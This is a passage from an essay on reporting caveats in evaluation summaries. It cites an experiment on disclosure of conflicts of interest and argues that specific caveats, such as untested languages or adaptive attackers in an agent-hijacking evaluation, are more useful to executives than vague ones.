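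A disclosure can even make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment was about conflicts of interest, but an author who has put the limitations on page 40 may likewise feel freer to state the findings boldly on the first page.

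The objection is valid for vague caveats. "Results may vary" and "testing has limits" apply to every evaluation, so executives can't use them. The objection is weaker for a caveat like "we haven't tested Portuguese", which an executive can read in a second and use to decide what to ask for. Legal disclaimers can go in the full document, where they will still protect the author.

When two caveats matter together, as the wide interval and the untested adaptive attackers did in the hijacking example, keeping only one leaves out information the reader needs. A writer with room for one line can combine them, as in "Could exceed the 10% limit if attackers adapt."
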